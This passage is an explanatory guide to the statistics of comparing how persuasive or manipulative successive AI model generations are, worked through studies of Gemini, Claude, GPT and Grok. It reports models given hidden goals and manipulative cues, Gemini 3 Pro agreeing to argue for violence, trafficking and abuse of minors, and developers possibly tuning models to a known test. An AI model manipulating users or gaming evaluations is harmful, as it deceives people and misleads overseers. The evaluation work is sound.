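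## How many participants does a human study need?

A trial that compares how far two models change people's minds usually needs hundreds of participants per model, and sometimes more than a thousand. The calculations follow the same logic as those for a set of prompts, but people add more noise. Two models can answer the same prompts, and a paired comparison then removes much of the variation due to which prompts were chosen. With people, the first conversation may change a participant's opinion before a second one on the same subject. Each participant therefore usually talks to only one model, and chance differences between the groups remain in the result.

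People also respond very differently to the same treatment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether people resist ChatGPT's arguments more after reading that it is biased against their party. In their pilot study, agreement with an economic misconception fell by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale, but the standard deviation of the change was 1.43 points. With 100 people per model, the standard error of the difference between two models would be 1.43 × √(2/100), or 0.20 points. The trial would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.57 points or more. If the first model matched the pilot average, the second would have to be about 60% more persuasive.

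Many of the most important outcomes, such as a changed vote, a signature or a donation, are yes or no. They don't capture a shift from strong to mild opposition, so each participant provides less information than they would on a rating scale.

### Measuring opinions before the conversation

Much of the variation in people's final opinions was there before they met the model. If researchers ask for an opinion beforehand, they can use it to predict the final one and compare the models on what the prediction leaves unexplained. This is usually done with a regression that includes the first answer, known as analysis of covariance. The number of people needed in each group is then

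n = 2 × (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (1 − R²) / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations of the outcome, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the earlier measurements explain.

DiGiuseppe and Robison wanted 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the persuasive effect in their pilot. With z(β) = 1.28 for 90% power, the formula gives about 934 people per group without adjustment. They assumed an R² of 0.50, which halves this to 467, and their simulation gave 500. With four groups they needed 2,000 people, and they aimed to recruit 2,500 because some would hold no misconception and others would fail checks for AI-written answers.

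The reduction in sample size was smaller than planned. The regression in the finished study, with 2,144 participants, had an R² of 0.156, for which the formula gives about 790 people per group. This is probably because the study kept only people who already agreed at least moderately with a misconception, so their first answers were too similar to predict much. The standard error of the main effect was 0.056 standard deviations, giving the study about 75% power to detect an effect of 0.15. The observed effect was larger, at 0.22, so the study detected it despite having less power than planned. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%.

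Subtracting each person's first answer from their final one is a cruder adjustment than regression. If answers are equally spread before and after the conversation, subtraction reduces the variance only when the correlation between the two answers is above 0.5, and increases it when the correlation is lower. Regression doesn't have this problem. With either method, researchers should adjust only for things they measured before the conversation. A participant's trust in AI afterwards, for example, may be an effect of the model, so adjusting for it could hide part of the difference between the models.

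DiGiuseppe and Robison write that they have no scientific justification for their target of 0.15 standard deviations. They chose it because even a persuasive effect cut by a quarter would still be large. Someone planning a comparison of two model generations also has to use judgement in choosing a target, and detecting 0.10 standard deviations instead of 0.15 takes 2.25 times as many people.

### Odds ratios

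Studies with yes-or-no outcomes often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no difference between the groups.

In the public policy part of the DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, one outcome was a belief flip, in which a participant who began on the opposite side from the model switched to its side. Of the people who talked to a model with a hidden goal, 232 flipped and 276 did not. Of those who read information cards instead, 174 flipped and 379 did not. The odds ratio is (232/276)/(174/379), or 1.83.

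The share of people who changed their minds rose from 31% to 46%, which is 1.45 times as high. The odds ratio of 1.83 doesn't mean that 83% more people changed their minds, because an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares only when the event is rare in both groups.

The confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the odds ratio, because the logarithm follows a bell curve more closely. Its standard error is

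SE(ln OR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the four counts. Here it is 0.128. Adding and subtracting 1.96 of these from ln(1.83), then converting back, gives an interval of 1.43 to 2.35. The smallest count matters most, so a trial with few flips gives a wide interval however many people took part.

A formula converts an odds ratio into standard deviations, on the assumption that a yes-or-no answer reflects an underlying opinion that has or hasn't passed a threshold:

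d = ln(OR) × √3/π

An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.15 standard deviations corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3. A yes-or-no outcome loses information, so a trial needs more people to detect the same effect. Without adjustment, a trial needs about 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 with 80% power if the outcome is measured on a scale. If the outcome is yes or no, it needs about 850 per group when half the comparison group says yes, and about 1,500 when only 15% say yes.

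Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used this conversion to plan a study of how different kinds of training make a small open-weight model more persuasive. They started from an earlier finding that GPT-4, when given personal information about its audience, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. That odds ratio of 1.81 converts to 0.33 standard deviations. For 95% power with five groups, their software gave a total of 731 people, about 146 per group.

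That 95% is the power to detect that the five groups differ in some way. The study's hypotheses were about particular pairs of groups. With 146 people per group, the power to detect a difference of 0.33 between two groups is about 80%. The assumed effect was also optimistic for these comparisons, because a gap between GPT-4 and a human is weak evidence of the gap between two versions of one model.

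The study analysed 835 people, who each read ten texts on different issues. Averaging over ten issues reduces the noise in each person's score, much as resampling does for an item's score. Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage (p = 0.006). A further stage of training on preferences between arguments added only 0.03 (p = 0.81). With about 175 people in each of those two groups, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −0.18 to +0.24, so it doesn't rule out a modest gain, as Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge.

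### Did Gemini 3 Pro become more persuasive?

A dispute over one of Google's models shows why these calculations matter. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to manipulate people. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position.

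Participants rated their opinion before and after. Google also recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause, and calculated odds ratios against the flashcard group. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the versions of Gemini 3 Pro were significantly more effective than flashcards on most measures. The two generations did not differ significantly from each other, and the results were far from Google's alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

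It isn't clear how many people talked to each model. The caption to the results gives 421 people in the adversarial condition and 189 in the control condition "for each model", but those numbers add up to 610, the total reported for the whole study. If 610 covers everyone, the 421 people were split between the two models, about 210 each. The size of the control group fits this reading, since an even three-way split would put about 203 people in each group. But Google may have deliberately assigned about two people to a chatbot for every one who read flashcards. In that case, each model could have had its own 421 people, and 610 would be the total for one model's comparison.

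In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI objected to Google's interpretation. Their paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, points out that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and argues that the error bars were too wide for the test to confirm even a change of that size. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely both more willing to persuade and more effective at it, but that Google had too few data points to establish this with confidence.

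Assumed numbers help to weigh the objection. Suppose 15% of people flip their belief after talking to the older model and 26% after talking to the newer one, which is an odds ratio of 2. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people per group for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². This gives about 205 people per model.

However, in the later DeepMind study, which describes the methods behind the Gemini 3 results in more detail, only people who began on the opposite side from the model could have a belief flip. They made up about 44% of participants in its public policy experiments. The table shows the power to detect the assumed doubling, depending on how many people talked to each model and how many of them could flip.

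| | Everyone counts (as for petitions and donations) | Half the participants count (as for belief flips) |
|---|---|---|
| 421 people per model | 98% | 81% |
| 421 people shared between the models | 81% | 52% |

If the models shared the 421, about 105 people per model counted towards belief flips, and the test would have missed a true doubling about half the time. To detect a smaller rise, from 15% to 20%, with 80% power, a trial needs about 900 people per model who count towards belief flips, and therefore about 1,800 participants per model.

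Kowal and colleagues are therefore right that the result doesn't show the two models to be equally effective, which would take an equivalence test. The doubling is also uncertain. With 105 people per model, 16 flips for the older model and 27 for the newer one would give an odds ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 3.8. An observed odds ratio of 2 or more would occur in about one test in six if the newer model's true rate were 20%, and in about 4% of tests if it were the same as the older model's. An estimate that draws attention because it is large is likely to be too large, as are significant results from tests with low power.

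How much to believe in the doubling depends on how much one expects effectiveness to change between generations. Suppose the odds of a flip typically rise or fall by a factor of up to about 1.35 from one generation to the next (one standard deviation on the log scale). Given the observed odds ratio of 2 from 105 people per model, the best estimate of the true odds ratio is then about 1.3, and the probability that effectiveness rose at all is about 90%. On these assumptions, Kowal and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the change, but a doubling overstates its size. They also base their argument on the two measures of belief and don't discuss petitions or donations.

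The objection is weaker against Google's safety decision, which depended on whether the model came near the alert thresholds. A model can become more persuasive without doing so. The objection does apply to the report's summary table, which lists "no significant uplift versus prior models" as a key result, because readers can easily take that to mean there was no increase.

### What 10,101 participants can show

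Four months later, DeepMind published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Within each subject, they randomly split participants about evenly among three conditions. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. The second talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the third read information cards that favoured one side.

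The study measured two changes of belief, flips and strengthening, and two kinds of action. It counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale on the same side. The actions were committing in principle, such as by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and committing money from the participant's own bonus.

The researchers used chi-squared tests to check whether an outcome depended on the condition. These tests compare how many people in each group had each outcome with how many would be expected if the condition made no difference. The researchers also used chi-squared tests to compare the three countries, with the conditions combined. They ran eight tests per subject, 24 in all, so about one false alarm would be expected by chance.

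They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/24, the next with 0.05 × 2/24, and so on. The largest p-value that passes its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one. Where a test was significant, the researchers compared the groups in pairs and adjusted those p-values too. In the health experiments, for instance, the model instructed to manipulate flipped 55% of eligible people and the cards flipped 46%. The p-value was about 0.006 before adjustment and 0.035 after.

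The table gives the odds ratios for the model with instructions to manipulate, compared with the cards, and their 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
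| Commitment of money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Part of that pattern comes from the comparison cards. The health cards, which presented the arguments as focus-group reviews, flipped 46% of eligible people, compared with 31% for the policy cards. Because an odds ratio depends on the comparison group as much as on the model, the same model can have different odds ratios in trials that use different comparison material.

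Results also varied by country. All 12 tests for differences between the three countries were significant after correction. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. All participants in Google's November test were in the UK.

Even a study of 10,101 people has limited precision for any one comparison. In public policy, the model flipped about 49% of eligible people when it had instructions to manipulate and 46% when it didn't, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.40). With about 500 eligible people in each group, that comparison had 80% power only for a gap of about 9 points. Comparing two generations of a model on policy questions in an experiment of the same size would have the same limit. This study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it provides no evidence about whether that model is more manipulative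 than its predecessor.

### Comparing several models in one experiment

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. Participants talked to a chatbot about raising the US minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants, and a placebo group had no persuasive conversation. They reduced the five-point answers to whether or not the person supported the position. They estimated each model's effect with a regression that included participant characteristics measured beforehand, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did.

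The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and the second, in November 2025, had 6,157. The table shows the effects on the minimum wage question, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 (1.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 (1.4) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 (1.2) | Gemini 3: 13.6 (1.4) |
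| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 (1.1) | GPT-5: 14.5 (1.4) |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 (1.1) | Grok 4: 10.7 (1.4) |

Samples of this size can distinguish the most persuasive model from the least persuasive, but not models ranked next to each other. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 points if the two estimates are treated as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models were compared with the same placebo group. The gaps between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2.2 points) and between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 (0.9 points) could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also describe GPT and Gemini as similar.

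Pooling both issues and both directions of argument increased the standard errors to between 2.9 and 5.1 points. The pooling method treats the four combinations of issue and direction as a small random sample. However, all the models were more effective when they argued for the policies than against them, and this shared pattern largely cancels out when models are compared with each other. The case for a stable ranking rests mostly on Claude repeatedly coming first and Grok last, and less on the pooled figures.

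The table's two columns aren't directly comparable, so apparent changes between generations, such as the 2.8-point gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, may not reflect differences between the models. In August the chatbots always argued against raising the minimum wage, while in November they argued against whatever view the participant already held. Grok 4 was the same model in both experiments, but its effect fell by 2.0 points.

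Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it allows a rough comparison between them. GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead, a relative gain of 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.5, which is borderline evidence of an increase. Claude's relative gain was 2.8 points and Gemini's was 1.5, both well within the range of chance. All three gains depend on the same two Grok results, so an unlucky result for Grok in November would have inflated all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability drive a substantial increase in persuasiveness. The models they tested outperformed campaign advertisements, but neither experiment directly compared an older and a newer model from the same company.

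The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. In the August experiment, with the two issues pooled, GPT-4.1 had an effect of 17.1 points when the researchers simply asked it to persuade and 12.7 points when they told it to rely on information. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 on either issue.

Comparisons between separate studies are even less reliable. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (December 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. It estimated heterogeneity (I²) at 76%, meaning that about 76% of the variation between the studies' results comes from real differences between them, such as their topics, formats and participants, rather than from sampling error. The results vary about twice as much as their standard errors alone would predict.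 If one team measures the older model and another measures the newer one, a difference between their results may therefore come from the studies rather than the models. Randomly assigning people to one model or the other in the same experiment, with the same instructions and comparison group, removes that source of error.

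## When do differences across several model generations amount to a trend?

A comparison of two models shows whether those two differ, but claims about progress usually go further, for example that models become more manipulative with each generation. Two scores can't support such a claim, because a straight line passes through any two points. A trend test uses the scores of several generations to estimate the slope, which is the average change in score from one generation to the next, and checks whether a slope of zero is compatible with the data.

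A trend test also replaces many comparisons with one. Five models make ten pairs. If all five had the same true rate, at least one pair would still differ significantly in about 29% of evaluations, so an analyst who looks for the largest gap will often find a significant difference that is due to chance.

### Fitting a line to five generations

Suppose five successive generations manipulate on 12, 15, 13, 18 and 17 of 100 items. On a chart the rates seem to climb. The slope of the best-fitting line is

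b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the number of the generation, x̄ is the average of those numbers and yᵢ is the generation's rate. The generations lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the middle one, and the squares of these distances add up to 10. The slope is therefore (−24 − 15 + 0 + 18 + 34)/10, or 1.3 points per generation.

Each rate has its own standard error, between 3.2 and 3.8 points here. If the five sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the slope is

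SE(b) = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × SEᵢ²) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

which gives 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.9 to +3.5 points per generation. Over the whole series, that means anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 14, so the data don't exclude a flat line. The five rates are also compatible with a single true rate of 15% for every model. A chi-squared test of that hypothesis gives p = 0.73.

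A spreadsheet's regression function would put the standard error of the slope at 0.55, half the figure above, because it estimates the error from how far the points lie from the line. These five rates happen to lie closer to the line than sampling error would usually put them, so that estimate is too small. When the number of items behind each rate is known, the standard error should never be smaller than sampling error alone would make it.

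A test this size has 80% power only for a slope of about 3.1 points per generation, which would raise the rate from 12% to more than 24% over the series. Detecting a true slope of 1.3 points would require about 590 items per model. If all the models answer the same items, the analyst can instead calculate a slope for each item and average them, which usually gives a narrower interval, as paired tests do for two models.

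The middle generations add little precision to the estimated slope. The first and last rates alone give a slope of 1.25 points per generation with a standard error of 1.24. The middle generations are mainly useful for showing whether the change is steady. If a behaviour stays at 5% for four generations and jumps to 30% in the fifth, the fitted slope is 5 points per generation, but no model's rate is 5 points above its predecessor's.

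### Why more items cannot remove the scatter between releases

The calculation above accounts only for error from the chance selection of items and answers. Training adds another source of error, because each released model is one result of a process that could have turned out differently. Developers choose the data, the safety training and when to stop, and random numbers determine the order in which the model sees its training examples. If a developer repeated the process, the new model might manipulate somewhat more or less often, even if it were tested on an unlimited set of items.

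If the true rates of successive releases scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of each observed rate is τ² + p(1 − p)/n. Only the second term shrinks as the number of items, n, grows. The table shows the standard error of the slope over five generations when the rate is about 15%.

| Items per model | No scatter between releases | Scatter of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
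| 100 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,600 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 points |

With a scatter of 5 points between releases, using 16 times as many items hardly improves the estimate of the trend. Adding releases helps more, and ten releases with 100 items each would give a standard error of 0.7 points. The analyst also has to estimate the scatter from the releases. Five releases give a poor estimate of it, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18.

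The scatter between releases matters when someone claims that a company's training methods are producing increasingly manipulative models, or predicts what the next model will do. A regulator who asks whether the model now on sale manipulates more than its predecessor needs to account only for the error from items, answers and judges.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured this kind of scatter in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. After several weeks of trying to improve the models' scores with better data, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the training examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 Greek questions.

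The standard deviation of these scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. They calculate that confirming their largest effect (6.3 points) at 90% power would take about 11 training runs per method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both of which were beyond their resources.

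Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Two gave nearly the same result, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail in this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The study also measured reasoning accuracy in fairly small models, not manipulation, and some behaviours were much more stable than accuracy. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time. How much a tendency to manipulate would vary between training runs is unknown, and outsiders can't find out for a commercial model because companies normally release the result of only one run.

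### The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval

The closest available substitute is to test many releases from the same company on the same items, as FAR.AI has done with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and statements that nearly everyone would consider harmful. The last category has 20 statements on each of five subjects: physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture.

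The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who at first disbelieves the statement. A separate GPT-4o judge decides whether each of the model's messages attempts persuasion, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The test therefore measures how readily a model agrees to persuade when told to, not how often it would do so unprompted.

Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless statements, and most did so on nearly all the controversial ones, so comparisons between models depend mainly on the 100 harmful statements. The table gives the share of these on which each model attempted persuasion in its first message. The later results come from the February 2026 update by Kowal and colleagues.

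| Company | Models in the 2025 paper | Models in the 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59%; GPT-4.1: over 15% on some subjects, refusal on others; o3 and o4-mini: near 0% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet: near 0%; Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: nearly all; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: nearly all; Gemini 3 Flash: markedly lower than Gemini 3 Pro |

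The jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. If "nearly all" means 95 of 100, the gap is 60 points with a standard error of 5.2. Statements on the same subject tend to be similar, which increases the standard error, but even a design effect of 5 would leave the gap about five standard errors from zero.

Judge error couldn't produce a gap that large either. Kowal and colleagues scored GPT-4o's messages with five different judges and with two different models playing the user, and the attempt rate on harmful statements ranged from 56% to 74%. That 18-point spread is much smaller than the jump in Gemini's rate, though it could hide or create a moderate difference between two models scored by different judges. The paper's error bars show only the variation over five sampled conversations, so they omit both this spread and the variation due to which 100 statements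 the researchers chose.

A large jump between two models is not a trend. Google changed the version behind the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" twice while Kowal and colleagues were designing their test, so they had results for three versions, from March, May and June 2025. The May version attempted persuasion on harmful statements at a very high rate. In the June version, the rates for physical violence and sexual assault of minors were about 50 percentage points lower. Gemini 3 Pro refuses far less often than the June version but probably differs little from the May version. Kowal and colleagues found "no overall trend" towards refusal in the Gemini Pro releases.

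The other series don't show a steady direction either. Claude 4 Sonnet refused almost every harmful statement, Claude 4 Opus from the same generation attempted about 30% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none. Google's smaller Flash models moved in the opposite direction from its Pro models. An analyst who chose one model per generation could find a rising, falling or flat trend for the same company, depending on the models chosen.

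Some of these changes were probably responses to the test. The researchers shared an early version of their results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they think this contributed to the improvement in the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies that know about a test can train their models against the behaviour it measures. This is good if the training generalises, but a lower score may overstate how much the models' persuasive behaviour has changed outside the test.

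Results are also hard to check later when a developer changes a model without changing its name. Google withdrew the older versions, so nobody can now run them on new items or at new settings. Testers can reduce this problem by recording the exact version and date of each test and by keeping the models' answers, which a new judge can still score.

### What else changed between the two models?

Ruling out chance does not identify what differed between the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Kowal and colleagues found that it attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful statements at the low setting and about 25% at the high one. That difference, from the same model on the same statements, is larger than the difference between the two generations.

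At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion less often than the 35% reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 100 statements each, a gap of 10 points has a standard error of 6.4, so the two rates are compatible with no change. The comparison therefore shows either a severe deterioration or no clear difference, depending on the setting. The low-setting result still matters for safety because developers can build products that use that setting, but a claim about generations should state the setting and compare the models at settings as similar as possible.

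The pattern doesn't hold for other companies' models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost no harmful persuasion at any reasoning setting. The wording of the instructions had a smaller effect on Gemini 3 Pro. Its rate was 75% after the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one presenting the task as a research study and one urging maximum effort.

Google's own tests also found more manipulative cues from Gemini 3 Pro than from its predecessor, so the increase FAR.AI found is less likely to be a peculiarity of its test. Google's results support an increase between these two models, but they provide no evidence about earlier or later ones.

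### Series without sample sizes

Developers often publish scores for several releases without the information needed to test the differences between them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) both include MakeMeSay, a manipulation test that OpenAI designed. One model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4's win rate is 12% in the 2025 card and 13% in the 2026 card, which also reports 8% for Grok 4.20.

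Neither card states how many games the models played or gives an interval for the win rates, though the earlier card gives the number of questions in some other tests, such as 1,000 in a test of honesty. A reader therefore can't tell whether the fall from 13% to 8% is significant. If each model played 100 games, the interval for the change would run from about −14 to +4 points. The fall would become significant at about 290 games per model and would be clearly significant at 1,000.

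The 2026 card also reports how often three releases validated a user's persistent delusions in simulated conversations: 4% for Grok 4, 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20. xAI links Grok 4.20's lower rate to its training against sycophancy, which may be right. But the rate is half that of Grok 4 and a quarter that of Grok 4.1, so the size of the improvement depends on which release is the baseline. With rates this low, a few conversations could account for most of the differences, unless the number of scenarios was large.

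### Testing many behaviours at once

That card compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 on 11 measures of undesirable behaviour. With that many comparisons, false alarms become likely. If a new model is no different from the old one on any of 20 independent behaviours, and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 11 independent tests at the 5% significance level, one per behaviour, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. Related behaviours, such as flattery and agreement with false claims, tend to produce false alarms together, which lowers this chance but does not remove the problem.

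The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 20 tests only p-values below 0.0025 count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests at or below 5%. The Holm correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

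The Benjamini-Hochberg correction that Akbulut and colleagues applied is less strict, because it allows a small share of the significant results to be false alarms. Suppose 20 tests produce the six p-values below and 14 others above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
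| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

The newer model differs significantly on six behaviours without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. Holm is the better choice for a public claim that a particular behaviour has become worse, where a single false alarm would be damaging. A developer choosing which behaviours to retest on new items can use Benjamini-Hochberg, because one or two false leads would do little harm.

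Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. To keep 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.0025, a test needs about 1.9 times as many items as at 0.05. The correction also has to count tests that the analyst ran but did not report, which is one reason to fix the list of tests beforehand.

Strong effects remain significant under any of these methods. In a 2026 study of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed the AI's advantage. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, two did. The advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed more with the position and among those who knew less about the issue. Both p-values were below 0.001, so they would also have passed Holm's thresholds.

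### Persuasion studies that fit a slope over many models

The evidence of a trend is better for efficacy, because some studies have measured many models in one experiment. In 2024 Anthropic compared three generations of Claude models in two classes, compact and frontier. In each class, participants found each generation more persuasive than the one before.

The order alone is weak evidence. The comparison had two compact models and three frontier models, and if all five had been equally persuasive, both classes would still have come out in the right order by chance about one time in 12. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter more than the order. Anthropic also reported that arguments by its best model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ statistically from arguments by human writers. An Axios headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), made the stronger claim of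 equality, which needs an equivalence test. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

Later studies replaced the generation number with model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, used 24 models to generate 720 messages on 10 US political issues. The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, reports 25,982 participants. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

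Comparing models by size is cleaner than comparing them by generation only if the models are otherwise alike. Companies later train their models to follow instructions and hold conversations, each in its own way, and this post-training can affect persuasiveness as much as size does. According to the preprint, the researchers therefore gave all the open-weight models the same additional training before comparing them.

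Hackenburg's team then moved from single messages to conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also from 2025, had nearly 77,000 British participants and covered 707 political topics, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The researchers estimated the slope from 17 base models trained with very different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

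This interval is narrow and far from zero, so the upward slope is well established for these models. Comparing only two models would usually miss a change of that size. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, each model's effect had a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a comparison of two such models would detect a true gain of 1.6 points only about 13% of the time. The 17 models span four orders of magnitude in size, so the total change along the line is much larger than the error of any one model, which makes it possible to detect a gain too small to see between neighbours.

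The slope describes the effect of a tenfold increase in computation. It does not translate directly into a change per generation, because a new generation may use three times as much computation as the last or about the same amount. Companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and random errors in estimates of it tend to make the fitted slope too shallow. The researchers also warn that differences in post-training may distort the relationship for models that companies had tuned themselves.

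An interval for the slope also doesn't show much about where the next model will fall, because it describes the average relationship and individual models scatter around the line. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 6 points separated Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Grok 4. If the two studies' scales are comparable, that is almost four times the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computation, so the choice of company could matter more than a generation or two of growth. The *Levers* study predicts gains of 1.59 and 3.19 points for models 10 and 100 times larger than today's, but these predictions depend on the line continuing beyond the data.

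The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues can't extend this slope because it was designed to compare AI with people, and its main estimates combine all six models it used, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. It does suggest a possible reason why newer models might appear more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a human debater's, sent at a human pace, its effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). On the *Levers* slope, a 4.2-point change would correspond to roughly a 400-fold increase in computation.

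The number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for most of the differences between the study's 13 human and AI conditions (R² = 0.89). This is a correlation between group averages, so something else that varies with the number of claims could be responsible. But if a company's newer model writes longer replies with more claims, a trial would probably show a rise in persuasiveness that a limit on reply length could largely reverse. Researchers who compare generations can report reply length alongside the effects and add a condition in which every model writes replies of the same length.

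## What does fixing the comparison in advance add?

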